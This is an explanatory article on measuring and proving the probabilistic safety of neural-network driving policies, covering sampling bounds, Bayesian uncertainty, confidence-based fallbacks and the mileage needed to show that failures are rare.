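Michelmore and colleagues estimate the probability of no failure by simulation instead of calculating it directly. They run the policy many times, count the runs in which the car stayed in the safe set throughout, and divide by the total. Each run is like the toss of a biased coin, so standard results on coin tosses give the likely size of the error in the estimate.

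Let θ be the error that the researchers are willing to accept and γ the chance that the real error is larger than that. A result known as Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error above θ to 2*e*^(−2*n*θ²) after *n* independent runs. Setting this equal to γ and solving for *n* gives the number of runs that is enough:

*n* > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

With γ = 0.05, the estimate has a statistical confidence of 95 percent. (This describes the estimate and has nothing to do with how sure the car was of its steering.)

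| Allowed error θ | Runs needed when γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 |
| 0.01 | about 18,400 |
| 0.001 | about 1.8 million |
| 0.00000001 (10⁻⁸) | about 2 × 10¹⁶ |

Reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many runs. Increasing the statistical confidence takes far fewer extra runs. At an error of 0.05, cutting γ from 0.05 to 0.001 only raises the number of runs from 738 to 1,521.

The formula is practical because researchers know before they start how many runs they need, and can do them all at once on different computers. The size and design of the network don't matter, because the method depends only on whether each run went well. *RECREG* (2026) still uses the same bound to estimate how likely a learning program is to reach an unsafe state within a set number of steps.

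But the bound is of no use for very rare failures. The human rate of fatal crashes in the United States is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, so an error of 10⁻⁸ would be nearly as large as the rate itself. Reducing the error even to 10⁻⁸ with one-mile simulated runs would require simulating about 5,600 times the distance that all Americans drive in a year.

Computing power is only part of the problem. Absolute error, which allows the same margin whatever the true value, is the wrong thing to control. Suppose a policy fails less than once in a thousand runs. Someone who ran no simulations and wrote down "safety = 1" would be within 0.001 of the truth. That figure would meet the stated precision, yet it could not distinguish a car that fails once in 2,000 runs from one that fails once in 2 billion. An upper bound on the failure probability is more informative. *SMC-ES* (2026), which concerns automatically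 designed controllers, provides a test that gives such a bound. If no simulated run fails, the probability of failure is below a chosen level with a stated statistical confidence. Michelmore and colleagues note that other sampling schemes may need fewer runs.

### The roundabout test

Michelmore and colleagues tried their measure in the CARLA simulator. The car started about 10 metres from a roundabout and had to take the first exit without crossing boundaries that the researchers had drawn on either side of the route. Crossing a boundary counted as a failure, whether or not the car hit anything. The network controlled only the steering, using greyscale images from one forward-facing camera, shrunk to 64 by 48 pixels. It learned from drives by CARLA's built-in autopilot, all in "clear noon" weather.

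The researchers used Bayesian neural networks. An ordinary trained network has fixed weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In a Bayesian network, each weight has a probability distribution instead, so the outputs for the same input vary, and their spread measures how uncertain the network's prediction is. A car can use that measure to slow down or stop, but in this test it followed the most likely steering angle.

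Calculating the exact distribution of the weights is infeasible for networks like these, so the researchers compared three approximations. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo collects many samples of the weights. Variational inference fits a bell-shaped curve to the distribution. Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off parts of the network each time the network runs.

| Method | Safety over all weathers tested (within 0.05) | Main problem |
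|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | 0.91 | Veering into the roundabout's centre lane |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.766 | Widely varying outputs, which took more runs over the boundary |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.58 | Failure in rain |

Monte Carlo dropout was the only method with a perfect safety score of 1.00 in clear weather, the condition it was trained in. Its score was 0.87 when the tests included other conditions but not rain, and 0.58, the lowest of the three methods, when rain was added. The network and the roundabout were the same throughout, so someone could have truthfully reported any of these figures by choosing which weather to include.

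The size of the drop depends on the share of runs that are in rain. If a third of the runs were in rain and the network failed all of them, its overall score would be two thirds of 0.87, or 0.58. If one run in ten were in rain, the same network would score 0.78. A score for a particular city should therefore reflect how often it rains there.

Even the perfect score of 1.00, with its margin of 0.05, is compatible with a failure on one turn in twenty. That margin is small enough to rank the three methods across all weather conditions, because their ranges don't overlap, but far too large to show that any of them is safe enough for road use.

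The network is tiny by 2026 standards, so the results are weak evidence about current cars and more useful as a demonstration of the measure. Michelmore and colleagues suggest using low scores to find where a network needs more training data. They also expect, though they didn't test it, that training the dropout network in all weathers would give it a perfect score again.

### From a short manoeuvre to a long drive

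If a car gets through a roundabout, which takes a few seconds, with probability 0.99, and the outcomes are independent, it gets through forty in a row with probability 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 percent. The best method in the roundabout test scored 0.91, which would give about 2 percent. The margin of error grows as well. A true value of 0.86 would give 0.2 percent over forty roundabouts, and a true value of 0.96 would give 20 percent, so even a reasonably precise estimate for one roundabout leaves the safety of a whole drive highly uncertain.

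Lengthening the horizon has the same effect on much better systems. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) models a driverless car that meets hazards at junctions. In its worst case, where the driving policy could fail in any hazardous situation at a rate of only 10⁻⁵, the probability of an accident exceeded 3 percent after 9,100 hours, or about seven years of driving for 25 hours a week. If the risk was constant, a car's probabilistic safety would be 0.97 over the whole period but about 0.999997 over a single hour.

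Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the manoeuvres are independent, and they often aren't. A car that leaves one roundabout close to the kerb begins the next stretch in a worse position than a car in the middle of its lane. In the invented example above, a drifting car is about ten times as likely to fail over three steps as a centred one. Tests that start every manoeuvre with the car centred in its lane would miss this.

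The alternative is to simulate each combination of manoeuvres as a whole, but the number of combinations grows quickly. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that breaks long scenarios into basic ones, simulates each, and combines the results using statistical weighting. In the paper's tests, the method gave accurate results for combinations that had not been simulated, and took less computing than simulating each one from scratch.

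### Proving a lower bound

Even with a large sample, there is a chance γ that the estimate is off by more than the stated error. Some researchers instead try to prove that the probability of safety is at least a certain value. They usually use Abate and colleagues' backward calculation, dividing the possible states into small cells to make it manageable and assuming the worst case within each cell. The result may understate the probability of safety but, within the model, never overstates it.

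Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, applied this to a simulated object, not a car, that has to move around obstacles to a goal. Four numbers describe the object completely, two for position and two for velocity. Unlike in the roundabout test, the Bayesian network here predicts how the object will move when a given force acts on it. The researchers first calculated a lower bound for a policy that had learned the task by ordinary means, then designed a new policy by trying 100 possible forces in each cell and keeping the one with the best bound.

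| Obstacle layout | Successful simulated runs, learned policy | Successful simulated runs, redesigned policy | Average lower bound, learned policy | Average lower bound, redesigned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | 0.789 | 0.94 | 0.212 | 0.789 |
| Three obstacles | 0.805 | 0.94 | 0.192 | 0.597 |
| Zigzag of five triangles | 0.815 | 1.00 | 0.189 | 0.710 |

The redesign raised the bound by a factor of roughly 3.5, while the success rate in simulation rose by about a fifth. Most of the gain in the bound therefore came from making the policy's safety easier to prove. The learned policies reached the goal safely about 80 percent of the time, yet the average guarantee for them was only about 0.2. A low bound isn't evidence that a policy is dangerous. It may only mean that the worst-case assumptions were too crude. (The comparison is loose, because the bound is an average over all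 cells, including places that the object seldom visits.)

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the bound depends on computing effort. The study examined networks that advise a pilot to climb, descend or carry on when another aircraft approaches. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which the two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For each cell, a checking program found all the advice the network could give there. The calculation then assumed that the network gave the worst of this advice and that the aircraft moved into the worst cell it could reach.

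In a simplified version of the problem, the researchers could at first prove only that the probability of a near-collision was at most 1, which is true of any probability. Dividing the critical regions into smaller cells, without changing the networks, lowered this upper bound to 0.372, then 0.0305 and finally 0.0268. For the full problem, about ten days of computing gave an upper bound of 0.0605 from the worst starting position, 40 seconds before the aircraft would pass. For two aircraft in level flight, the bound was 0.0473. Ordinary simulations gave somewhat lower probabilities, as they should if the bound is valid.

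Six percent is far from the rates that matter on roads, and the methods are hard to extend to cars because the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the situation. Katz and colleagues' networks each have four inputs, and the researchers say their method won't scale well to images. The roundabout camera's picture has 3,072 pixels. If each pixel's range were split into just a dark half and a light half, the number of cells would have 925 digits.

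Another approach avoids the backward calculation by finding a certificate, a function that gives every state a number and meets conditions that researchers can check. Suppose the number is at most 1 at the start, at least 100 in every unsafe state, never negative, and never rises on average as the system moves. Then the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1 in 100. In *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), one neural network learns such a function while another learns to control the system, so that training favours controllers whose safety can be proved. Checking the conditions everywhere can still require dividing the state space into cells. *VeRecycle* (2025), which studies how to recover part of a guarantee after the system changes, describes one such method.

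### What each guarantee assumes about the world

All these probabilities come from a model of the world, so they are "proven" only for that model. For the roundabout figures, the model is the CARLA simulator with the chosen weather. If real rain affects a camera differently from simulated rain, more simulated runs won't correct the error.

Katz and colleagues' upper bound of 0.0605 assumes that the pilot responds after a short delay and accelerates in the opposite direction to the advice 20 percent of the time, and that the other aircraft is equally likely to have any of three accelerations. These assumptions are meant to be cautious, but if real pilots were worse, the true probability could exceed the bound.

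Wicker and colleagues' bound holds for the motion their network has learned to predict, plus a fixed kind of random noise, so a model that understates its uncertainty can give a stronger guarantee. For the layout with one obstacle, they repeated the analysis using variational inference, which tends to understate uncertainty. The average bound for the learned policy was 0.399, compared with 0.212 under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

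The calculation also draws new weights for the network at every time step, so it treats the model's errors as independent from one step to the next. Real errors are more likely to persist. If a model overestimates how well a car brakes, it will probably do so for the whole drive. Persistent errors can do more damage than random ones of the same size, as they do in steering, so the bound may overstate safety.

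*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) examined an automatic emergency brake in the CARLA driving simulator that uses a neural network to detect obstacles. Test runs produced 330 crashes, which put the true chance of a collision between 0.62 and 0.70. The paper tested whether mathematical models of the detector, fitted to separate data, could predict this chance. Models that took the measured detection rates at face value never gave a range that contained the true value, while models that allowed for sampling error in those rates did so at every setting tried.

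In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), Peper, Miao and colleagues express the doubt about the model as a second probability. They first fit a model of how far a vision system misjudges its position, with a range for each error rate, and calculate the lowest probability of success that those ranges allow. They then collect data where the system will operate and estimate how likely the model is to still hold there. The result combines the two probabilities, for example a 95 percent chance that the system is safe with probability at least 0.9.

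This is less misleading than a single figure, but it still assumes that the controller and the physics of the vehicle are known exactly. The researchers' main example is a toy problem in which a car rocks back and forth to get up a hill. In the second layer, some states had so little data that the lowest confidence over all states was uninformative, so the researchers suggest reporting the median instead. Up to half of the states may then have a lower confidence than the reported one, and these may include the dangerous states.

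Images remain the main obstacle to proofs about driving policies. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces the camera with a network that generates an image from the state, so a program can trace the whole loop from state to image to command. It covers a braking system in CARLA and three simpler control problems. Any resulting guarantee applies to the generated images, so its value on a road depends on how closely they match what a camera would record.

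None of this proves that a car is safe in traffic. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that formal verification of networks that drive from camera images is much less developed than benchmark testing, and that the public evidence for their safety is still mainly benchmark results. According to the survey, practical systems will probably need additional mechanisms to monitor or restrict the network while the car is moving.

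## What changes when the car acts on its own confidence?

One way to restrict a network while the car is moving is to check its confidence in each command. Michelmore and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a car approaching an obstacle in the middle of the road. Steering left or right would avoid it, and the driving policy scores the two as equally good. A policy that minimises squared error will output the average of the two angles, which is straight ahead, so the car drives into the obstacle.

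In this example the possible commands form two groups with nothing between them, and a car can measure that gap. It could then use its fallback for when it is unsure, which is to slow down, stop or hand control to a person.

### Many networks in one

An ordinary network can attach a probability to each steering angle, but it calculates these probabilities from a single set of weights. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018) points out that they can be high even for images far from anything in the training data. For example, a network trained only on motorways will still return a steering angle for a dirt track.

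A Bayesian neural network, the kind used in the roundabout test, has a probability distribution for each weight. Training starts from a broad distribution, called the prior, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(weights | data) ∝ P(data | weights) × P(weights)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Weights that reproduce the recorded steering well become more probable. Drawing a value for every weight produces an ordinary network, and drawing again produces a slightly different one. The probable networks steer similarly on images like those in the training data, because they all fit that data well. They may steer differently on unfamiliar images, so disagreement between them is a sign that the car has left the conditions it was trained for.

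Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the only one of the three approximations in the roundabout test that assumes nothing about the shape of the updated distribution, and it approaches that distribution as it draws more samples. Variational inference is easier to use with large networks. Monte Carlo dropout is the simplest to add, since many networks already use dropout during training and it only has to be left on while the car drives.

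For all three, Michelmore and colleagues made only the last three or four layers probabilistic. The earlier layers, which pick out features of the image, had fixed weights, so the sampled networks all used the same features and differed only in how they responded to them.

### Decision confidence and mutual information

Decision confidence is the probability that a network drawn from the distribution gives nearly the same command as the one the car has chosen:

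P(|f(o) − π(o)| ≤ ε)

Here *o* is the current camera image, π(*o*) is the chosen command, *f*(*o*) is the command from a randomly drawn network, and ε is the largest difference that still counts as agreement.

Suppose steering runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right) and ε is 0.1. Of 100 sampled networks facing the obstacle, 50 steer at −0.5 and 50 at 0.5. If the policy steers at the average, 0, its decision confidence is 0 because no sampled network is within 0.1 of that command. If it steers at −0.5, the car misses the obstacle and the decision confidence is 0.5. On an empty, familiar road, perhaps 96 of the 100 networks would be within 0.1 of the chosen command, giving a confidence of 0.96.

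That 0.96 measures agreement among networks, not what happens to the car, which is what probabilistic safety measures. It therefore does not mean the command has a 96 percent chance of being safe.

Estimating decision confidence requires running the network many times on each image. Under the sampling formula used for probabilistic safety, an estimate within 0.05 of the true value, at 95 percent statistical confidence, requires 738 runs. A car making ten decisions a second would therefore need more than 7,000 runs a second. The 2018 study used 128 runs per image for its own uncertainty measures. If decision confidence were estimated with 128 runs, the formula would guarantee an error of at most 0.12 at the same statistical confidence.

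Michelmore and colleagues combine decision confidence with mutual information, which depends on entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the possible commands, and it is zero when one command has all the probability. Mutual information is the entropy of the networks' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions.

| What 100 sampled networks predict | Entropy of the average prediction | Average entropy of each prediction | Mutual information |
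|---|---|---|---|
| All give left and right 50 percent each | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 50 are certain of left, 50 of right | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 80 are certain of left, 20 of right | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

(The values use natural logarithms.) Mutual information is high when individual networks make confident but conflicting predictions. It would not help with the obstacle if every network rated left and right as equally good, because the networks would agree. However, it can reveal a problem that decision confidence misses. If 80 of 100 networks assign all their probability to left and the other 20 assign all of theirs to right, a car steering left has a decision confidence of 0.8. That seems reassuringly high, even though a fifth of the networks predict with full confidence that the car should steer right.

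### The parked-car test

The warning system that Michelmore and colleagues built has three levels of response.

| Decision confidence | Mutual information | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or more | 0.45 or less | Drive on |
| 0.7 or more | Above 0.45 | Slow down |
| From 0.6 up to 0.7 | Any | Slow down and alert the operator |
| Below 0.6 | Any | Brake and alert the operator to take control |

With networks split 80 to 20, the car would slow down. With an even split, it would brake.

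They tested the system in the CARLA simulator by placing a car 40 metres from a parked one on a single road. As at the roundabout, the network controlled only the steering and picked the most likely angle, rather than averaging left and right as in the opening example. In unfamiliar conditions, the network trained by variational inference had a probabilistic safety of 0.00 without the warning system and 0.90 with it. In the conditions it was trained for, its safety with the system was 1.00, and the car never stopped to request help. Each figure has a margin of error of 0.05.

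The large gain came from stopping, and the network was no better than before at getting past a parked car. A typical successful run ended with the car stationary and waiting for someone to take over, but a driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat to do so. The remaining failure rate, somewhere between 5 and 15 percent, is also very high for a hazard as ordinary as a parked car.

### Do the thresholds carry over?

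If the confidence thresholds are too low, the car drives on when it shouldn't, and if they are too high, it keeps stopping to ask for help.

Michelmore and colleagues first ran the networks towards the obstacle without a warning system, saw how uncertainty rose on the approach, and chose uncertainty thresholds that would catch a similar rise. The conditions were unfamiliar to the networks, but the researchers had already seen how uncertainty changed in them. The result of 0.90 shows that suitable thresholds exist for this hazard, but it is weak evidence that the same thresholds would work for a child running into the road.

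The best mutual information threshold varied between experiments. In the 2018 study, it was 0.612 for spotting a bad steering angle and 0.501 for predicting a crash three seconds ahead, compared with 0.45 in the parked-car test. The scale also depends on how many outputs the network can produce. The maximum mutual information is 0.69 with two possible commands and 5.3 with the 200 steering angles in the 2018 study.

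In *Automatic AI controller that can drive with confidence*, Kumari, Kumar and colleagues (2024) used the same uncertainty threshold on several tracks of a racing simulator. They trained a Bayesian network on one track, and it completed a similar one unaided. On more twisted tracks, a person took over the steering at some hairpins after uncertainty had stayed above the threshold for a tenth of a second. Their measure of uncertainty divides the spread of the steering commands by the average command, so it can become very large on a straight road, where the average is close to zero, even if the commands barely differ. A threshold that works at hairpins could therefore give false alarms on a straight.

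Some researchers set thresholds by a statistical rule. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robot arms, uses a set of successful runs to choose a threshold that is guaranteed to trigger false alarms in no more than 5 percent of further successful runs. The guarantee holds only in conditions like those of the collected runs, and it doesn't cover how many failures the alarm will catch.

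### Warning of a crash in time

A warning is useful only if it leaves time to act. The 2018 study ran a dropout network at about 15 miles an hour in Udacity's driving simulator and recorded its uncertainty until it crashed. Mutual information, a measure of that uncertainty, peaked between 1.2 and 5.2 seconds before the crashes. It was most informative three seconds before a crash, or about 20 metres away at that speed. A threshold set for that moment detected 73 percent of crashes and gave a false alarm in 28 percent of normal driving.

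Those rates are far better than chance but useless for triggering a stop. If one moment in 1,000 came three seconds before a crash, there would be about 380 false alarms for every correct one.

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco later found a better signal. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), they compared dropout with deep ensembles, which are groups of ordinary networks trained from different random starting weights. They set the alarm thresholds using only sunny laps, then tried to predict 265 cases in which a simulated car left the track because of bad weather, darkness or deliberately flawed training.

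| Method | Failures caught | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 runs per image | 92% | 37% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 78% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% |

These results, averaged over warnings one to three seconds ahead, are some of the best evidence that a threshold set in familiar conditions can work in unfamiliar ones. The ensemble of five also needed little computing time, taking 2.5 milliseconds per image on a desktop computer.

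The ensemble of 50 networks detected every failure in extreme weather, even three seconds ahead. In milder rain, fog and snow, it detected all of them one second ahead but only 70 percent three seconds ahead. Mildly unfamiliar conditions may therefore be harder, because the images look normal enough that the networks agree for longer. The task was also much simpler than city driving, since the cars only had to stay on a track at a steady 30 miles an hour.

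### Safety of the car with its fallback

A fallback affects how the car steers and brakes, so it is part of the driving policy. Any calculation of the car's probabilistic safety must include it. Decision confidence affects probabilistic safety only through what the car does in response, so even a perfect measure of confidence does not make the car safer if the car does not act on it.

Suppose a hazard appears on 1 journey in 1,000 and always defeats the network. A monitor detects 90 percent of these cases, and the fallback then prevents a failure 95 percent of the time. In a million journeys:

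- the hazard appears 1,000 times;
- the monitor misses it 100 times, and the car fails each time;
- the monitor detects it 900 times, and the fallback fails in 45 of them.

That makes 145 failures in a million journeys. The probability of failure per journey drops from 0.001 to 0.000145, a nearly sevenfold improvement. A perfect fallback would leave 100 failures and a perfect monitor would leave 50, so improving the monitor could prevent more failures in this case.

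The 90 percent has to be the monitor's success rate on hazards that the network gets wrong. Conditions that cause the network to fail may also cause errors in a monitor that relies on the same images, so a test that includes many easier cases could overstate the monitor's performance.

The calculation also leaves out false alarms. Let *a* be the share of ordinary journeys with a needless stop and *h* the chance that such a stop causes a failure. False alarms add about *a* × *h* to the probability of failure. If a tenth of journeys have a needless stop and one such stop in 1,000 ends in a crash, false alarms add about 100 failures per million journeys, bringing the total to 245. If one needless stop in 117 ends in a crash, false alarms cause as many failures as the fallback prevents.

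A monitor can give a false alarm on a tenth of journeys because it makes many checks on each one. Suppose it checks once a second and gives a false alarm on one check in 10,000. If the checks are independent, almost 9 percent of 15-minute journeys will include a false alarm.

### When stopping is the hazard

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan. TechNode (2026) reported that some had stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. There were no reports of injuries. According to Newsday, police blamed a "system malfunction", so the stoppage may have had nothing to do with low confidence. It still shows that stopping can leave a car stationary in fast traffic, and that many cars can stop at once when they share software. Fog that lowered one car's confidence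 could do the same to every car in a district.

Braking can injure people even without a collision. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* summarises a September 2026 TechCrunch investigation based on US workplace safety data. The investigation found that cars from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, caused dozens of injuries to test drivers in 2025, including sprains and whiplash. The most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that wasn't there.

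Whether any of this lowers a car's probabilistic safety depends on which states the safe set includes. If it includes every state in which the car has not collided, a taxi stopped in a fast lane counts as safe until something hits it, and a passenger's whiplash without a collision does not count as a failure. The parked-car test doesn't raise this issue because it has one moving car and one obstacle, with no traffic behind that could hit the car when it brakes.

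A car that always stops would score as safe. Raising the decision confidence threshold to 1 would nearly produce such a car, because the warning system would brake at the slightest disagreement. Michelmore and colleagues checked that the car never stopped needlessly in familiar conditions, which guards against this.

*Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) includes such a check in its measure. Its "decision accuracy" is the average of two rates: how often a policy gets cleanly through scenes it can pass, and how often it stops in scenes where it should. A car that always stops gets 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so it scores 0.5. One recent policy, BridgeDrive, scored only 0.26, even though its ordinary driving score of 71.8 was the fourth-highest in the comparison. In 12 versions of a test with a blocked gap ahead, BridgeDrive never stopped, while the policies TF++ and TFv6 stopped every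 time.

### Confident and wrong

A more basic weakness of confidence-based fallbacks is that networks can agree and still be wrong. All the sampled networks learned from the same recordings, so they can make the same mistakes. Michelmore and colleagues' networks also shared their early layers. The 2018 study mentions a fatal crash in 2016 in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a lorry from a bright sky. If the shared layers miss such a lorry, every sampled network will drive on as if the road were open, with a decision confidence close to 1.

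In *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), Wicker, Patane and colleagues tried to prove that Bayesian networks would be unsure about unfamiliar images. One network, trained to recognise three kinds of German traffic sign, was right 96 percent of the time. The unfamiliar images were American signs, nonsense signs and random noise. They found that a network can be provably unsure about noise without being provably unsure about more structured images, though it may still be unsure about them. Random noise is the least useful of the three cases, since the surprises on a road are nearly always objects with a recognisable shape.

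Predicting the risk directly has the same problem. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025), on using camera images to estimate the chance of staying safe, warns that such estimates become unreliable in new conditions. They can also produce more false alarms in those conditions.

A car may also be sure of what it sees and still choose badly. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined simulated collisions with road users set on a collision course with the car. The planner DiffusionDrive had detected the other road user before 95.9 percent of its collisions, and another planner, SparseDrive, had done so before 95.8 percent. A monitor that measured only uncertainty about which objects were present would probably have missed most of these collisions. One that measured uncertainty about the planned path might have done better.

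### Uncertainty in recent driving systems

Uncertainty also helps predict failure in newer systems. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) sorted 113,000 simulated drives by dropout uncertainty. The share that ended in a collision, left the road or did not finish was 1.01 percent in the tenth with the lowest uncertainty and 14.96 percent in the tenth with the highest. After a simple adjustment fitted to training maps, the predicted failure rates closely matched the observed rates on new maps.

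This relationship is strong but a poor basis for deciding when to stop. If the car stopped on every drive in the most uncertain tenth, about 85 percent of those stops would be unnecessary. Some drives in the other nine tenths would still fail.

*Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a fallback reduces the performance of a leading planner, Hydra-MDP, which scores thousands of candidate paths. The study sorted a sample of these paths into five groups by direction, from sharp left to sharp right, and measured how evenly the scores were spread among the groups. When this evenness passed a threshold, the fallback replaced the planned path with the closest of 20 cautious ones. The study tested the fallback on NAVSIM, the offline benchmark on which human drivers score 94.8.

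| Version of the planner | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 98.4 | 86.5 | 90.3 |
| Fallback when unsure | 99.7 | 8.2 | 64.2 |
| Test-time training | 99.5 | 85.9 | 92.6 |

The fallback made collisions rarer, but the car made very little progress. Three other uncertainty signals gave similar results, with progress scores between 9.6 and 13.2. The signal in the table was the best at identifying failures, but it detected only 62.8 percent of them. Accuracy is misleading here too. This signal classified 73.6 percent of scenes correctly, while a monitor that never gave a warning would have been right for 84.4 percent, because most scenes had no failure.

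Sima and colleagues' alternative, test-time training, adjusts the network during the drive so that its scores favour one direction more clearly. It kept nearly all the progress and most of the safety gain. However, reducing a network's uncertainty does not always correct its mistakes. In one example, the planner was confident in a bad path, and the adjustment left its choice unchanged. The tests were also offline, so they could not measure how the adjustments would affect a long drive.

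The car can also ask a person for help. In *SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025), the VAD planner requested human input when its candidate paths disagreed or changed abruptly. A language model then weighed the human's plan against the car's. In 180 closed-loop scenarios in the CARLA simulator, the collision rate fell from 46.1 to 38.9 percent, or 13 fewer collisions. In one case, VAD alone stopped too close to an unfamiliar object and hit it when the car moved off again. With human input, the car changed lanes and went round the object. The researchers acknowledge that more testing is needed with people responding in real time, since a person who has not been watching the road may need several seconds to understand the situation.

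Other systems try to find a safer path instead of stopping:

- *DriveSafer* (2026) checks the planned path against a map and supplies another if the first would leave the road. Of 12,146 test scenes, 340 received a score of zero, compared with 653 for the planner it was based on, and progress improved.
- *SUPER-AD* (2025) labels each part of the scene as drivable, not drivable or uncertain, so the planner can take doubtful areas into account.
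- *UnsDrive* (2026) uses uncertainty to choose among candidate paths. Together with two other changes, this cut the collision rate in an offline test by nearly 75 percent.
- *DriveMind* (2026) keeps several possible plans with a weight for each. In one example, it starts with four equally weighted plans as a cyclist comes into view and ends with a weight of 0.78 on slowing down and 0.22 on stopping.

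Keeping the plans separate, as *DriveMind* does, avoids the mistake of averaging a plan to go left with a plan to go right. These systems partly answer the objection that a cautious car gets nowhere. They are less effective against confident mistakes, because a system that uses uncertainty to choose a path gets no signal to change a plan that appears certain. The map check in *DriveSafer* is an exception, since it can reject a path however confident the planner is.

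A monitor may not need the network's internal confidence. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) compared two ways of predicting when the driving network VAD would plan badly. One used signals from inside the network, and the other used only the car's motion, its driving command and the planned path. Given one bad plan and one good one, the first method ranked the bad plan as riskier 86.8 percent of the time, compared with 92.4 percent for the second. A "bad" plan mainly meant one far from what the human driver did, which is a poor guide to crashes, but the second method also did better on a broad range of other failure measures.

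Some production cars already have a separate check. NVIDIA describes the driving software in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end network running alongside a conventional safety system, which adds redundancy and limits what the network can do. Such a system can block a dangerous command that the network issues with high confidence, unless it makes the same perception error as the network. It can also brake for things that aren't there. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* notes that emergency braking modules reduce the risk of hitting something ahead but can increase the risk of being hit from behind if they trigger too often.

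## How can anyone show that failures are very rare?

A backup braking system may prevent most of a network's mistakes, but a car's failure rate becomes harder to measure as failures become rarer. The most direct evidence is a long stretch of driving with no failures. The stretch must be longer to show a lower failure rate.

### The failure-free test

Let *p* be the probability of a failure in any one mile, so the car's reliability per mile is *R* = 1 − *p*. As with journeys, if the miles are independent, the chance of driving *n* miles in a row without a failure is *R*^*n*.

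Suppose a car fails exactly as often as the highest rate the tester would accept. If *n* is large enough that *R*^*n* is 5 percent, this car has only a 5 percent chance of a clean record, and a worse car has even less. A tester who sees a clean record can therefore reject the higher failure rates with a statistical confidence, *C*, of 95 percent. Setting *R*^*n* equal to 1 − *C* and solving for *n* gives

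*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

When *p* is small, ln(*R*) is almost exactly −*p*. At 95 percent confidence, ln(1 − *C*) is about −3, so

*n* ≈ 3/*p*

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a car fails less than once per million miles on average takes about 3 million miles without a failure. The distance falls to 0.7 million miles at 50 percent confidence and rises to 4.6 million at 99 percent. The 95 percent means that a car averaging exactly one failure per million miles would fail at least once in 95 percent of such tests. It is not the probability that the particular car tested is safe enough, which also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

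*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the formula to road deaths. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so people drove 99.9999989 percent of miles without a death. Showing with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars are at least that safe would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

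Many good cars would fail this test. A car that matched the human rate would pass only 5 percent of the time, one that was twice as safe would pass 22 percent of the time, and one that was ten times as safe would pass 74 percent. A tester can permit some deaths by planning a longer test, of about 435 million miles for one death or 578 million for two. The tester has to set the number of permitted deaths in advance, because extending the test after each death would give a dangerous car extra chances to pass.

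### Measuring the rate and comparing it with people

A record with no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Estimating the rate itself requires some failures to count. The margin of error on a count of *x* failures, as a fraction of the count, is about 1.96/√*x* at 95 percent confidence, so a margin of 20 percent requires 96 failures. At the death rate for human drivers, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the fleet of 100 cars.

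Showing that a car is safer than people is harder still if the difference is small. Let *h* be the human rate and *a* the car's true rate. Kalra and Paddock's formula for the mileage is

*n* = *a* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*h* − *a*))²

The 1.645 limits the chance that a car only as safe as human drivers will be declared safer to 5 percent. The 0.842 gives a car that is safer an 80 percent chance of passing. For a car with a death rate 20 percent below that of human drivers, the formula gives 11 billion miles. Leaving out the 0.842 reduces this to 5 billion, but the safer car then has only a 50 percent chance of passing. For a car with a death rate 5 percent below that of human drivers, the full formula gives 215 billion miles.

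| Aim, at 95 percent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a car 20 percent safer than people is safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

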